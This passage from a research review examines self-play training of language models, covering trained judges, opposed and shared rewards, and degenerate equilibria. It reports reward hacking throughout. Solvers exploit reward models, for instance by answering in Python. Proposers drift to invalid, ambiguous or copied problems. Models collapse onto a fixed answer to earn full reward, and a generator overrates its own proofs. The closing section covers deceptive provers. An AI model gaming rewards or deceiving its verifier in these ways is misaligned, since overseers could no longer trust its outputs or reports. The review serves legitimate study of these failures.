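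Claude's agreement with the subtask-amplification labels, by contrast, rose from 21.1% in the first round to between 70% and 80% in later ones. At first, the solver handled the parts too badly for the combined answer to be an improvement, so most of these labels were wrong. The judge trained on equal numbers of both kinds of label, so only about 55% of its labels in the first round would have agreed with Claude, barely better than chance.

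Despite this weak start, the system with Qwen3-4B-Base improved for all ten rounds, gaining 9.5 points on tasks with checkable answers and 11.2 on open-ended ones. R-Zero and a similar method, G-Zero, both peaked after two rounds. With the judge frozen, scores stayed close to the full system's for three rounds and then levelled off, finishing 1.66 points lower on checkable tasks and 4.44 lower on open-ended ones. Removing the subtask-amplification pairs lowered the overall score by 1.6 points, and removing the role-asymmetry pairs lowered it by 1.0.

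*J-Zero* attributes the plateau to the solver reaching the limit of what a frozen judge can distinguish, but a comparison of two judge sizes fits this explanation poorly. The table shows average scores over both types of task.

| Judge size | Frozen judge | Judge trained in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 35.8 | 37.5 |
| 8 billion | 34.5 | 37.6 |

The smaller frozen judge produced a better solver than the larger one, which we wouldn't expect if the judge's ability set the limit. The solver may have learned to exploit weaknesses that the larger judge happened to have. Training the judge helped at both sizes, so that benefit doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

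The judge's accuracy also rose outside the loop, from 92.6% to 94.0% on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. The largest gain, from 85.1% to 89.9%, was on pairs where the worse answer has the more elaborate style. This suggests that the combined answers didn't teach the judge to favour length and polish, which was a risk.

This is the best evidence here for training a judge inside the loop, but one model did not fill every role. The proposer and solver started as copies of the same base model, while the judge started as Skywork-Reward-V2, a separately trained reward model that shared no weights with the generator and was already good at predicting which answers people prefer. *J-Zero* therefore doesn't show that a model can train its own judge from scratch. The benefits may also depend on the base model, since the full system gained only 1.1 points overall with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as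 proposer and solver.

### A judge trained on expert labels

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a judge and a generator together on written mathematical proofs, using a much larger model from DeepSeek. Mathematicians first scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, or 0 for fundamentally flawed. The judge reads a problem and a proof, describes any errors and gives its own score $s'$. Its reward is $1-|s'-s|$, where $s$ is the mathematician's score.

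This reward alone would let the judge give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaw. The experts therefore also scored the judge's written analyses, and those scores were used to train a second judge, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported errors were real. Multiplying the judge's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average rating of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the proof scores less accurate. But the meta-verifier's ratings were both part of the reward and the measure of improvement, so some of the rise could come from the judge learning what the meta-verifier rates highly rather than inventing fewer errors.

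The generator starts from the judge's weights. Even so, when it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct when the separate judge could easily find errors. Shao and colleagues changed the generator's reward so that an honest assessment would pay. For a correctly formatted response, the reward is

$$R=0.76\,R_{\text{proof}}+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

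Here $s'$ is the generator's score for its own proof, $s$ is now the separate judge's score, $R_{\text{proof}}$ equals $s$, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ rates the generator's self-analysis. If the judge gives a proof 0, the generator earns nothing if it gave the proof a perfect score, and 0.24 if it also gave the proof 0 and explained the failure accurately. A complete proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. Unlike the models in Africa and Ting's Selfgrade condition, this generator can't raise its reward just by raising the grade it gives itself.

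In each round, the judge trains first, and the generator then trains starting from the judge's weights. From the second round on, the judge starts from a model that combines the abilities of both roles. The way the judge scores outputs therefore stays fixed while the generator trains, but it can change between rounds.

As the generator improved, its errors became harder for people to find. Shao and colleagues replaced much of the human work with repeated checking:

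1. The judge analyses each new proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports an error.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score pass this check, that score becomes the label.
4. If no reported error holds up, the proof receives a 1. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts.

If a single analysis finds a particular error 30% of the time, eight independent analyses would find it at least once 94% of the time, so the label can correct the judge's usual verdict. In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgment, but they don't give a figure.

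The final generator, using many attempts and repeated checking, fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 undergraduate Putnam competition. Human experts assessed these proofs, so the results don't depend on the system's own judge. But there was no comparison with a frozen judge, so it isn't clear how much retraining the judge contributed.

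*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* and *DeepSeekMath-V2* both use a meta-judge to evaluate the judge's output, but their training labels come from different sources. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* trained the judge on the model's own preferences, and within one round the meta-judge almost always favoured judgments that gave higher scores. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, experts first taught the meta-judge what a sound analysis looks like. The systems also differ in size and task, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

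A judge can correct its mistakes only if its new training labels can contradict its current verdicts. Experts and checkable problems can provide such labels. Labels can also be based on how the answers were produced, but the assumed ranking of those answers has to be tested, since it was initially wrong for most of *J-Zero*'s subtask labels. Having the judge check an answer repeatedly can also work, but only for errors it sometimes notices.

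## Whether opposed rewards keep generated problems useful

A judge, frozen or trained, only grades answers to the problems it receives. In proposer–solver training the problems change too, and many systems reward the proposer when the solver fails. These opposed rewards stop the two roles from settling on trivial problems that earn both high scores. But a solver can fail for reasons unrelated to a problem's value.

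### How a reward for failure drifts

A generator can lower the solve rate by writing problems that are impossible, ambiguous or needlessly complicated, all of which are easier to write than a sound problem that is hard in an interesting way. An impossible problem, such as finding two odd numbers that add up to 15, has no right answer. An ambiguous one, such as finding the area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 20, has many. A needlessly complicated one, such as adding forty numbers hidden in nested conditions, has a right answer, but the solver often misses it through a small mistake.

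Let $s$ be the share of attempts that solve a problem, and suppose the proposer's reward is $1-s$, as in Pu and colleagues' loop. Suppose the proposer writes three sound problems, with $s$ equal to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and a contradictory one that has no solution, so $s=0$. The rewards are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 1. Under GRPO, the contradictory problem gets an advantage of +1.57, while the sound problem with the highest reward gets only +0.07. Training therefore pushes the proposer almost entirely towards writing contradictory problems.

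*Absolute Zero* gives such problems no reward, but it needs a program to determine which attempts are right. R-Zero has no such program, so it measures uncertainty instead. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which extends R-Zero to questions about images, gives the reward for uncertainty as

$$r = 1-2\left|p-\tfrac12\right|$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. The table compares the two rewards. The same number means different things in the two columns, because the most common answer may be wrong.

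| Share of attempts | $1-s$, if this share is correct | R-Zero's reward, if this share gives the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

In R-Zero, the proposer's reward is only partly opposed to the solver's. The solver is rewarded for matching the most common answer, so its training tends to raise $p$. A rise in $p$ lowers the proposer's reward when $p$ is above one half and increases it when $p$ is below one half.

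The formula discourages problems on which every attempt gives a different answer, which would include many impossible ones, but it doesn't discourage ambiguous problems. If five of ten attempts at the rectangle problem assume a square and answer 25, three answer 24, and two answer 21, then $p$ is 0.5 and the proposer earns the maximum reward. A sound problem on which nine of ten attempts agree would earn only 0.2. In the rectangle problem, 25 becomes the label, and the solver learns to assume that rectangles are square.

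### Full opposition and an added quality reward

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested fully opposed rewards on general instructions, such as requests for advice or explanations. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct acted as both the proposer, which wrote the instructions, and the solver, which answered them. A separate reward model scored the answers. The proposer's reward for an instruction $q$ was $-V(q)$, where $V(q)$ is the average score of the solver's answers to $q$.

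A KL penalty kept the proposer from writing meaningless strings, but its instructions still became strange. An example from iteration 500 is an ordinary question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. One from iteration 1,000 is a request for a working submarine that dives to 100 metres on a single 12-litre scuba tank. By iteration 1,500, the instructions included a request for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. The later instructions are harder to answer well, but mostly because the tasks are impossible.

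Some runs ended in what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver answered most instructions in Python, whether or not code was useful, because the reward model scored code highly. The opposed rewards did not favor proposing instructions for which the scores reflected the quality of the answers.

The remedy was to add a second reward that both roles share. A frozen copy of the starting model rates each exchange out of seven, with two points for a clear instruction and five for a useful, readable answer. If $V_Q(q)$ is the average rating, the proposer's reward becomes $-V(q)+V_Q(q)$ and the solver's average reward becomes $V(q)+V_Q(q)$.

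For example, suppose a nonsensical instruction leads to an average score of 1 and a quality rating of 1, while a clear but demanding one leads to an average score of 3 and a quality rating of 6. Under pure opposition, the proposer earns more from the nonsensical instruction (−1 against −3), but with the quality reward it earns more from the clear one (3 against 0). The two roles' rewards now add up to $2V_Q$ instead of zero, so both gain from better exchanges. Both would also gain from exploiting errors in the frozen model that rates quality.

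Kuba and colleagues report that training with the quality reward could continue "effectively, indefinitely". The reward made little difference to their benchmark results. Against the original model, the fully opposed version won 40.1% of comparisons and the version with the quality reward won 40.6%. (Against itself, the original model would win a third of comparisons and tie another third.) The Python failure came from runs with a different reward model, so this comparison doesn't test whether the quality reward prevents that kind of failure.

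### Invalid questions in R-Zero

R-Zero improves models at first but makes them worse in longer runs. Huang and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B-Base gained 3.8 points on general reasoning after three rounds, although all its training problems were mathematical. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.2% before training to 49.1% by round three, then fell to 34.6% by round ten.

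To find out why, the researchers sampled 200 proposed questions from each round and had GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, decide whether each was valid. A question counted as invalid if, for example, it left out a condition or contradicted itself. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five.

R-Zero filters the questions before the solver trains on them, keeping those with a $p$ between 0.3 and 0.8. In round five, this lowered the share of valid questions to 27.64%, which implies that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. The filter removes questions to which the solver gives the same answer nearly every time, and many of those are valid questions that it can solve.

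The score fell along with the share of valid questions. To test whether the invalid questions caused the drop, Li and colleagues built two training sets of 1,273 questions each. Both contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the first set, and GPT-5.6-Sol repaired them for the second, changing their topic and difficulty as little as possible. The model trained on the first set finished at 46.5%, and the one trained on the repaired set at 49.9%.

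So invalid questions hold the solver back. Training on the original set, in which 40% of the questions were invalid, barely improved on the untrained model's 46.2%. But the repaired set also had 507 more valid questions, so the difference in results combines the harm from bad questions with the benefit of extra good ones. Training on the 766 valid questions alone would have separated the two effects. Ten rounds of R-Zero pushed the model below its starting point, but training on the original set did not, so the collapse must have another cause as well.

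Wrong labels are a likely cause. The solver's most common answer was right for only 2% of the valid questions in round ten, so by then the solver was learning errors even from well-posed questions.

An earlier study, *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, used GPT-4.1-mini to assess questions from a similar loop after five rounds with a 4-billion-parameter model. GPT-4.1-mini judged 90% of the filtered questions well-posed, but found the right answer attached to only 29% of them. That loop trained the solver on the proposer's own answers instead of the majority's, so the figures aren't directly comparable. GPT-4.1-mini may also have missed flaws that the stronger GPT-5.6-Sol would have caught. Both studies found that most of the training examples were faulty, but they differ on whether the fault lay in the questions or the answers.

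### Teaching the solver to reject questions

Li and colleagues propose a remedy called R-Quest, in which the solver can answer "invalid". Before self-play starts, it practises on R-Zero questions that GPT-5.6-Sol has labelled, and loses reward for rejecting a valid one. During self-play, it first checks each new question nine times. If $u$ is the share of checks that reject the question, the proposer's reward is

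$$r=\begin{cases}\tfrac12-u & \text{if } u>\tfrac12\\[2pt] \text{novelty}\times\min(p,1-p) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If seven of nine checks reject the rectangle problem, the proposer receives −0.28 instead of the maximum. To set the novelty term, a frozen copy of the base model compares the question with eight others from the same batch. The term is 0 if any of the eight is the same type of problem, and 1 otherwise. A question scores 1 about 43% of the time if 10% of the batch is of its type, but only 6% of the time if 30% is.

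| Qwen3-4B-Base | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Valid questions, round 1 | 76.5% | 88.0% |
| Valid questions, round 10 | 49.0% | at least 94.5% |
| Majority answer correct on valid questions, round 10 | 2.1% | 54.7% |
| Questions from the five most common types, round 5 | 69.0% | 24.0% |
| Best mathematics score in rounds 1–5 | 49.1% | 51.6% |
| Mathematics score, round 10 | 34.6% | 51.9% |

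The stability matters more than the 2.5-point gain in the best score. When the researchers removed the validity check, the score still collapsed in later rounds. Without the novelty check it declined only mildly, so the validity check seems more important.

The solver's checks weren't especially accurate. By round ten, it rejected 86% of the invalid questions in a held-out set, but its balanced accuracy was 73%, so it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones. A strict check may still be the better choice, because accepting an invalid question puts a false label into training, while rejecting a valid one just wastes the question.

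R-Quest's standard of validity came from a model outside the self-play loop, GPT-5.6-Sol, which labelled the examples for the initial training. Those examples also made up a tenth of the solver's data in every later round. GPT-5.6-Sol then measured how many questions were valid, so part of the measured improvement in validity may be the solver learning that model's standard. The benchmark scores don't have this problem. Freezing the validity check lowered the best mathematics score to 49.9%, slightly below the 50.3% reached with no validity check. As with *J-Zero*'s judge, a check that kept learning was more useful than a fixed one.

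### Theorems with valid proofs and little value

A proof checker removes the problem of wrong labels. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a program can verify line by line. They tried to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems, ranging from school to undergraduate level. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, uses three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write Lean proofs. The copies don't share weights during training. One is the solver, one is the proposer, and the third, called the Guide, rates the proposer's theorems.

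In each round, the proposer sees every target theorem that the solver has yet to prove and writes a related but simpler one. The solver attempts each theorem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs. The proposer's reward is a product:

$$R=R_{\text{solve}}\times R_{\text{guide}}$$

The first factor is $1-s$, but it drops to zero for theorems that the solver never proves and for the 30% that it proves most often. The second factor combines three ratings:

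$$R_{\text{guide}}=\max\big(0,\ \text{relevance}+(2-\text{complexity})+(1-\text{redundancy})\big)$$

Relevance to the target theorem ranges from 0 to 5, and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem includes unnecessary assumptions. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole rating zero, however relevant the theorem is and however well it matches the solver's ability. A relevant theorem (4) with a fairly simple conclusion (1) and no redundancy gets 4 + 1 + 1 = 6.

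When the researchers ran the loop without the Guide, the proposer learned to write conclusions that joined several alternatives with "or". More than 80% of its theorems eventually had this form, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Proving one alternative is enough, but the solver has to work out which one is provable, so irrelevant alternatives can lower the solve rate without making the mathematics deeper. Lean accepted the proofs, and the solver had more problems to train on than before, yet it proved fewer of the targets.

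The difference in targets proved was small, though. To compare methods beyond the end of training, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets proved so far and estimated that it would level off at 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. They advise caution about differences below 1.1%, so this one is only just large enough to take seriously. The full method's projected solve rate was 7% higher than that of reinforcement learning on the targets alone.

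Showing the proposer an unsolved target theorem seems to have mattered more than the Guide, which can't account for most of that gain. When the researchers removed both the Guide and the target theorems, the proposer still wrote many problems that were hard for the solver, but self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of the same model did with four attempts at each target. But the smaller model had made about 1,600 attempts at each target and had trained on the results, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is the better prover.

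The Guide also depended on outside help. The original model produced a readable rating only 54.7% of the time, so the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,048 well-formatted ratings written by GPT-4.1 mini. They then ran a long trial, read the proposed theorems, and revised the rubric to penalize the flaws they found. The final rubric names disjunctions as a mark of complexity. The Guide's success in preventing them therefore shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can apply a rule people wrote after seeing the failure, but not that the model would have noticed the failure itself.

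The Guide stayed frozen throughout. The average rating it gave remained high, and there was no sign that the proposer had learned to exploit it. But Bailey and colleagues expect that a frozen Guide won't be enough for the hardest theorems, because what makes a good stepping stone will change as the solver improves.

Changes in the solver can also leave the proposer without a reward. When the researchers trained the solver with CISPO, which compares answers within a group as GRPO does, the solver soon gave almost the same proof every time. Solve rates then clustered at 0 and 1, where the proposer gets no reward. The proposer therefore stopped improving, and self-play did no better than CISPO alone. For the main experiments, the researchers used a simpler method that trains only on correct proofs of theorems that the solver proves at most half the time, which kept the solver's proofs varied.

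### Loss of variety

R-Zero's proposer also became repetitive. In round five, Li and colleagues found that three types of problem made up 59.5% of the filtered questions.

R-Zero's penalty for near-duplicates should have prevented this, but a proposer can reduce the penalty by asking the same thing in different words. R-Zero groups questions that share many word sequences, and each question's penalty is its group's share of the batch. The most common type of question in round five was spread over 22 groups. If 66 of 200 questions were the same problem, each would be penalized 0.33 in a single group, but only 0.015 if they were spread evenly over 22 groups.

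Mishra measured variety by topic instead. His method, Prism, uses a small language model to convert each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then assigns the question to the nearest of 128 clusters. The base model's questions fell into 89 of these clusters. After R-Zero training, the trained model's questions fell into only 65, and one cluster held 951 questions, nearly 50 times the average. Almost all of those 951 asked for the smallest $n$ that makes one polynomial divisible by another.

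Prism multiplies the reward for suitable difficulty by a bonus for neglected clusters:

$$r=z(p)\left(1+5\,e^{-n_c/\bar n}\right)$$

Here $n_c$ is a running count of recent questions in the cluster and $\bar n$ is the average count over all clusters. The difficulty term $z(p)$ peaks at 1 when $p$ is 0.75 and is zero when $p$ is below 0.5 or above 0.9. At the peak, the reward is 6 for a question from an empty cluster, 2.8 for one from an average cluster, and 1.2 for one from a cluster with three times the average count.

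With this reward, the questions covered 107 clusters. The benefit for the solver is less certain. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Prism scored 81.0% and R-Zero 79.6%, a difference of seven problems. Mishra also tried bonus weights of 1, 3 and 8 instead of 5, and Prism scored 78.3%, 79.8% and 78.8%, so two of the four settings did worse than R-Zero. The clusters came from an existing collection of mathematics problems, so outside data defined what counted as variety. A question on which 75% of attempts agree earns the full difficulty reward even if it makes no sense.

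Another remedy is to show the proposer a few examples labelled by people. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) takes this approach. Mishra credits it with delaying the plateau, but argues that it biases the problems towards the topics people chose.

Vocabulary dropout leaves the reward unchanged and restricts what the proposer can write. For each batch, it blocks a new random 15% or 25% of the model's vocabulary, except tokens needed for formatting, so the proposer can't rely on one fixed template. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, most of the loss of variety in ordinary R-Zero happened between the first and second rounds, so a remedy that starts later may come too late.

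The effect of blocking tokens depended on model size. For the 8-billion-parameter model, blocking 25% of tokens raised the solver's average score from 39.4% to 43.8%. For the 4-billion-parameter model, blocking 15% raised it from 38.3% to 39.3%, but blocking 25% lowered it to 36.5%. The researchers suggest that a smaller model has fewer ways to express the same idea when its preferred words are blocked.

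Dropout did not improve correctness. In the last round with the larger model, 23% of the filtered questions had a correct answer attached with dropout, compared with 32% without it. But dropout produced far more questions of suitable difficulty (1,408 against 510), so the number with correct answers still doubled.

To separate the effect of variety from that of wrong answers, the researchers kept only the questions whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed and trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on them. The model scored 41.3% when trained on questions written with dropout and 38.2% when trained on those from ordinary R-Zero. Variety seems to help even when every answer is right, consistent with the smaller benefit of R-Quest's novelty check.

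### Rewarding the direction in which a problem moves the solver

Solve rates, cluster counts and rubrics are all indirect signs of whether a problem is worth solving. *CompassPlay* (2026), a paper from September, tries to estimate that value directly. Let $L_{\text{ref}}$ be the solver's loss on a set of reference problems that represent what it should learn, and let $g$ be the gradient of its loss on a verified solution to the proposed problem. A small training step of size $\eta$ on that problem reduces the reference loss by about

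$$L_{\text{ref}}(\theta)-L_{\text{ref}}(\theta-\eta g)\approx \eta\, g\cdot g_{\text{ref}}$$

where $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the gradient of the reference loss. This product also grows with the length of $g$, so a problem could score well just by having a large gradient. The proposer's reward is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

$$r=\frac{g\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\|g\|\,\|g_{\text{ref}}\|}$$

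Suppose there are only two weights and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is (1, 0). A problem with gradient (3, 1) points in nearly the same direction as $g_{\text{ref}}$ and gets a reward of 0.95. A problem with gradient (10, 30) has a larger dot product with $g_{\text{ref}}$, 10 compared with 3, but gets only 0.32 because it mostly affects the second weight. If the solver gets both problems right half the time, a reward of $1-s$ is 0.5 for both.

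The researchers tested this in *Absolute Zero*'s coding loop with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems with solutions, which neither role saw as text. A problem could earn the new reward only if the solver sometimes solved it and sometimes failed.

| Proposer's reward | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| None (only the solver trains) | 55.0% | 48.0% |
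| $1-s$ | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 58.4% | 50.4% |

Alignment beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. The mathematics result varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points over three seeds. Calculating the gradients added about a third to the computing time, and when both methods had the same computing time, the leads shrank to 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics. Those 32 problems also gave alignment outside information about mathematics that the difficulty reward never had.

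The method failed on the Lean theorems that Bailey and colleagues had used. Without an outside reference set, the researchers gave the proposer a theorem that the solver had already proved and used that proof as the reference. The proposer learned to copy the theorem. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies, many differing only in variable names. A copy has almost the same gradient as the original, so it earns nearly the maximum reward even though the solver learns nothing new from it. Under the plain difficulty reward, fewer than 1% were copies.

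Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differs from the original brought the share of copies below 0.5%. The corrected method then matched the difficulty reward's final total of proved theorems with 40% less computing time. After 150 rounds, with a single run of each, the totals were 2,031 and 2,010, so the gain was mainly in speed.

### Trained and frozen proposers

Leaving the proposer untrained removes the reward for difficulty that can lead to bad problems, but when Bailey and colleagues tried this, the number of useful problems fell steadily because the solver soon learned whatever the frozen proposer tended to write. The frozen proposer was better than none, but it led to fewer proofs than a proposer trained without a Guide, even though the trained proposer had collapsed into writing disjunctions.

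Opposition thus prevented stagnation, as intended. The proposer couldn't keep earning rewards from problems that the solver had mastered, so it had to write others. The coding results in *CompassPlay* are consistent with this. Rewarding difficulty raised coding scores by 1.9 points, although mathematics scores didn't improve and the comparison without proposer training is based on one run.

The effect of opposed rewards depended on which problems could earn the proposer a reward. In one system, Lean ruled out false proofs and the reward excluded theorems that nobody could prove, so the proposer could only make its theorems needlessly complicated, and the projected loss was 1.6 points. In R-Zero, where ambiguous questions could earn as much as sound ones, the solver ended up more than 11 points below the untrained model. The systems differ in many other ways, including that R-Zero's solver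 also learned from majority answers that were increasingly wrong. In both, however, the proposer drifted towards whatever made the solver fail with the least effort, and making the rewards more opposed would only have strengthened that incentive.

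## What happens when the roles are rewarded for agreeing

Instead of opposed rewards, both roles can receive the same reward, for example 1 whenever the solver's answer matches the one the proposer attached to the problem. Neither role can then increase its reward by making the other fail, but the two can settle on a degenerate convention, as in the invented puzzles about Anna's apples, where the answer was always 7.

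Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which the players want the same thing and can get it in several ways. The table below uses invented numbers. Each role either works out the answer or always answers 7, and both roles receive the reward shown.

| | Solver works it out | Solver always answers 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer attaches the answer it worked out | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Proposer always attaches 7 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

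The two roles agree only 80% of the time when both work out the problem, because either can make a mistake, but they always agree when both answer 7 every time. In either case, neither role gains by changing its strategy alone. Any other number would work as well as 7, so the game has one useful equilibrium and a huge number of arbitrary ones, all of which earn a higher reward.

Where training ends depends on where it starts. Let $h$ be the chance that two honest attempts agree, $m$ the chance that an honest attempt happens to match the fixed answer, and $q$ the share of the time that each role gives the fixed answer. Giving the fixed answer pays better than doing the work once

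$$q>\frac{h-m}{1+h-2m}$$

With the numbers in the table, the threshold is 44%, so training moves a model that rarely says 7 back towards working problems out. On harder problems, where two honest attempts agree only 30% of the time, the threshold falls to 18%. Rewarding agreement is therefore most dangerous on problems that the model can't solve reliably.

### Conventions between agents that talk

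Researchers saw this problem in smaller neural networks before they trained large language models in several roles. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis and colleagues (2017) trained two agents to negotiate in English over books, hats and balls, which each agent valued differently. The agents first imitated human dialogues and then practised with each other, and each agent's reward was the value of the items it won. When the researchers updated both agents, the messages drifted away from human English, so they updated only one and kept mixing human dialogues into its training.

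Each agent wanted the better half of the deal, but both earned nothing if they failed to agree, so their interests were only partly shared. Drift therefore doesn't require fully shared rewards. It was possible here because the reward depended on the deal and not on whether the messages were in English.

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou et al., 2020) studies a speaker that describes a picture so that a listener can pick it out. The paper distinguishes several kinds of language drift. A message can become ungrammatical, or it can stay grammatical but stop describing the picture. The listener can also learn to interpret a message differently from how a person would, which is hard to notice because each message looks normal.

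*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al., 2020) separates arbitrary conventions from useful ones by pairing agents from separate training runs. In its simplest game, two players choose among ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and get 1 every time. When paired with agents from other training runs, they match about one time in nine and average 0.11. The best choice with an unfamiliar partner is the 0.9 lever, because it's the only one that differs from the rest. Other-Play trains agents to choose it by randomly relabelling the equivalent levers for one partner, so the agents can't reliably match on any of the nine.

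The same test could help with a proposer and a solver. If one run had settled on 7 and another on 8, swapping their solvers would expose both habits. The swap wouldn't expose the leap-year error about 1900, because two runs from the same base model would both start with it.

There is little direct evidence of this kind of drift in two roles of one language model. The clearest cases from 2025 and 2026 involve agreement among several answers from a single role.

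### Agreement among samples

Evidence may be lacking partly because designers avoid rewarding a proposer and a solver for agreeing with each other. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, considered checking the solver's answer against the proposer's, but rejected the idea because both roles share the same weights and are equally likely to be wrong. For mathematics, they instead used a self-consistency reward like R-Zero's, which treats the solver's most common answer as the label. The proposer earns 1 unless the solver's answers all agree or all differ.

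With this method, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct improved from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations. When rewarded only for correct formatting, the model reached 82.6% on multiplication and 55.3% on equations. The reward for agreement therefore accounts for most of the gain on multiplication but less than a third of the gain on equations.

Rewarding agreement can improve accuracy because a majority vote is often more accurate than a single answer. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. The majority of five attempts is then right 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Training towards the majority therefore helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on the others. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that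 this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

This would only make a model more certain of answers it already favoured, but longer runs can have worse effects. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with this kind of reward in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They used existing mathematics problems but ignored the reference answers, taking the majority of 32 answers to each problem instead.

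This worked well at first. On three sets of competition problems kept out of training, average accuracy rose about as fast as it did with true answers and peaked at roughly double the starting level. But when the training problems came from DAPO, a collection of about 17,400 hard problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the run with true answers kept improving.

As accuracy fell, the self-consistency reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. By step 1,200, the model answered every problem with a few meaningless words followed by the number 1. One complete response was the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1.

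A model that gives the same answer to every problem gets the full reward each time, even on problems it has never seen. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this policy is optimal under the reward and may be easier to learn than mathematics. Greater certainty about each separate question can't explain why the model settled on 1, because 1 was surely not its most likely answer to most of the problems at first.

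Their other experiments fit this explanation:

- When they trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, accuracy didn't collapse over three passes through the data. The reward soon reached about 0.9, so a fixed answer had little left to offer.
- When they trained on just the 30 problems of a single competition, the model settled on one answer per problem and accuracy stayed high. Once all 32 answers agree, the advantages are zero, and training stops before the model learns a general shortcut.
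- When they computed the majority answers once, from the original model, training was stable and about as effective. The labels could no longer follow the model to 1, so answering 1 everywhere would have earned very little.

Easy problems may only delay the collapse, since the model also collapsed on MATH, an easier collection, when training continued for more than two passes over the data. Qwen3-14B-Base collapsed on DAPO as well, so the failure isn't limited to the 7-billion-parameter model.

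*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a similar collapse in Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, this time onto the answer 0. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams of sucrose in its reasoning, then gave 0 as its final answer. It could still do the chemistry, but its final answer no longer depended on the result. One run settled on 1 and another on 0, as we'd expect if the choice were an arbitrary convention, although the runs also used different models and data.

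Adding variety to the questions seems to help. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), three Qwen models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters declined sharply under majority-vote training, while a method that also uses rephrased questions remained stable. A model that gave the same answer to every question would also agree with itself across rephrasings, so rephrasing probably makes this shortcut harder to reach, though it would still be rewarded. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026), it is still unsettled when training without labels works.

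### Provers that help and provers that deceive

Rewarding agreement could be safer if the same judge also had to resist a deceiver. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces a game that combines the two. A verifier earns reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. A more powerful prover sends it a message and earns reward whenever the verifier says yes, even when the correct answer is no. The prover's interests therefore match the verifier's when the correct answer is yes and oppose them when it is no.

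In one task, a verifier must decide whether a picture contains a blue plus sign. The prover sends it the coordinates of the plus sign or, if there isn't one, of the patch that looks most like one. The verifier looks there and answers yes only if it finds a blue plus sign. The procedure is complete if some prover can always convince the verifier of a yes answer when it is correct, and sound if no prover can do so when it is wrong.

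The order of moves determines whether the players find a procedure like this. If they choose their strategies at the same time, they can get stuck in an equilibrium where the verifier ignores the prover. The prover then has no incentive to send useful messages, which leaves the verifier no reason to read them. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to reveal nothing about the answer. But if the verifier commits first, before seeing the question, every equilibrium is complete and sound, because the verifier has to plan for a prover that will exploit any weakness.

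Anil and colleagues also trained verifiers alongside provers that always cooperated, and those verifiers were easily deceived. This is the most direct evidence here against giving two roles a fully shared reward, although it comes from small networks on artificial tasks.

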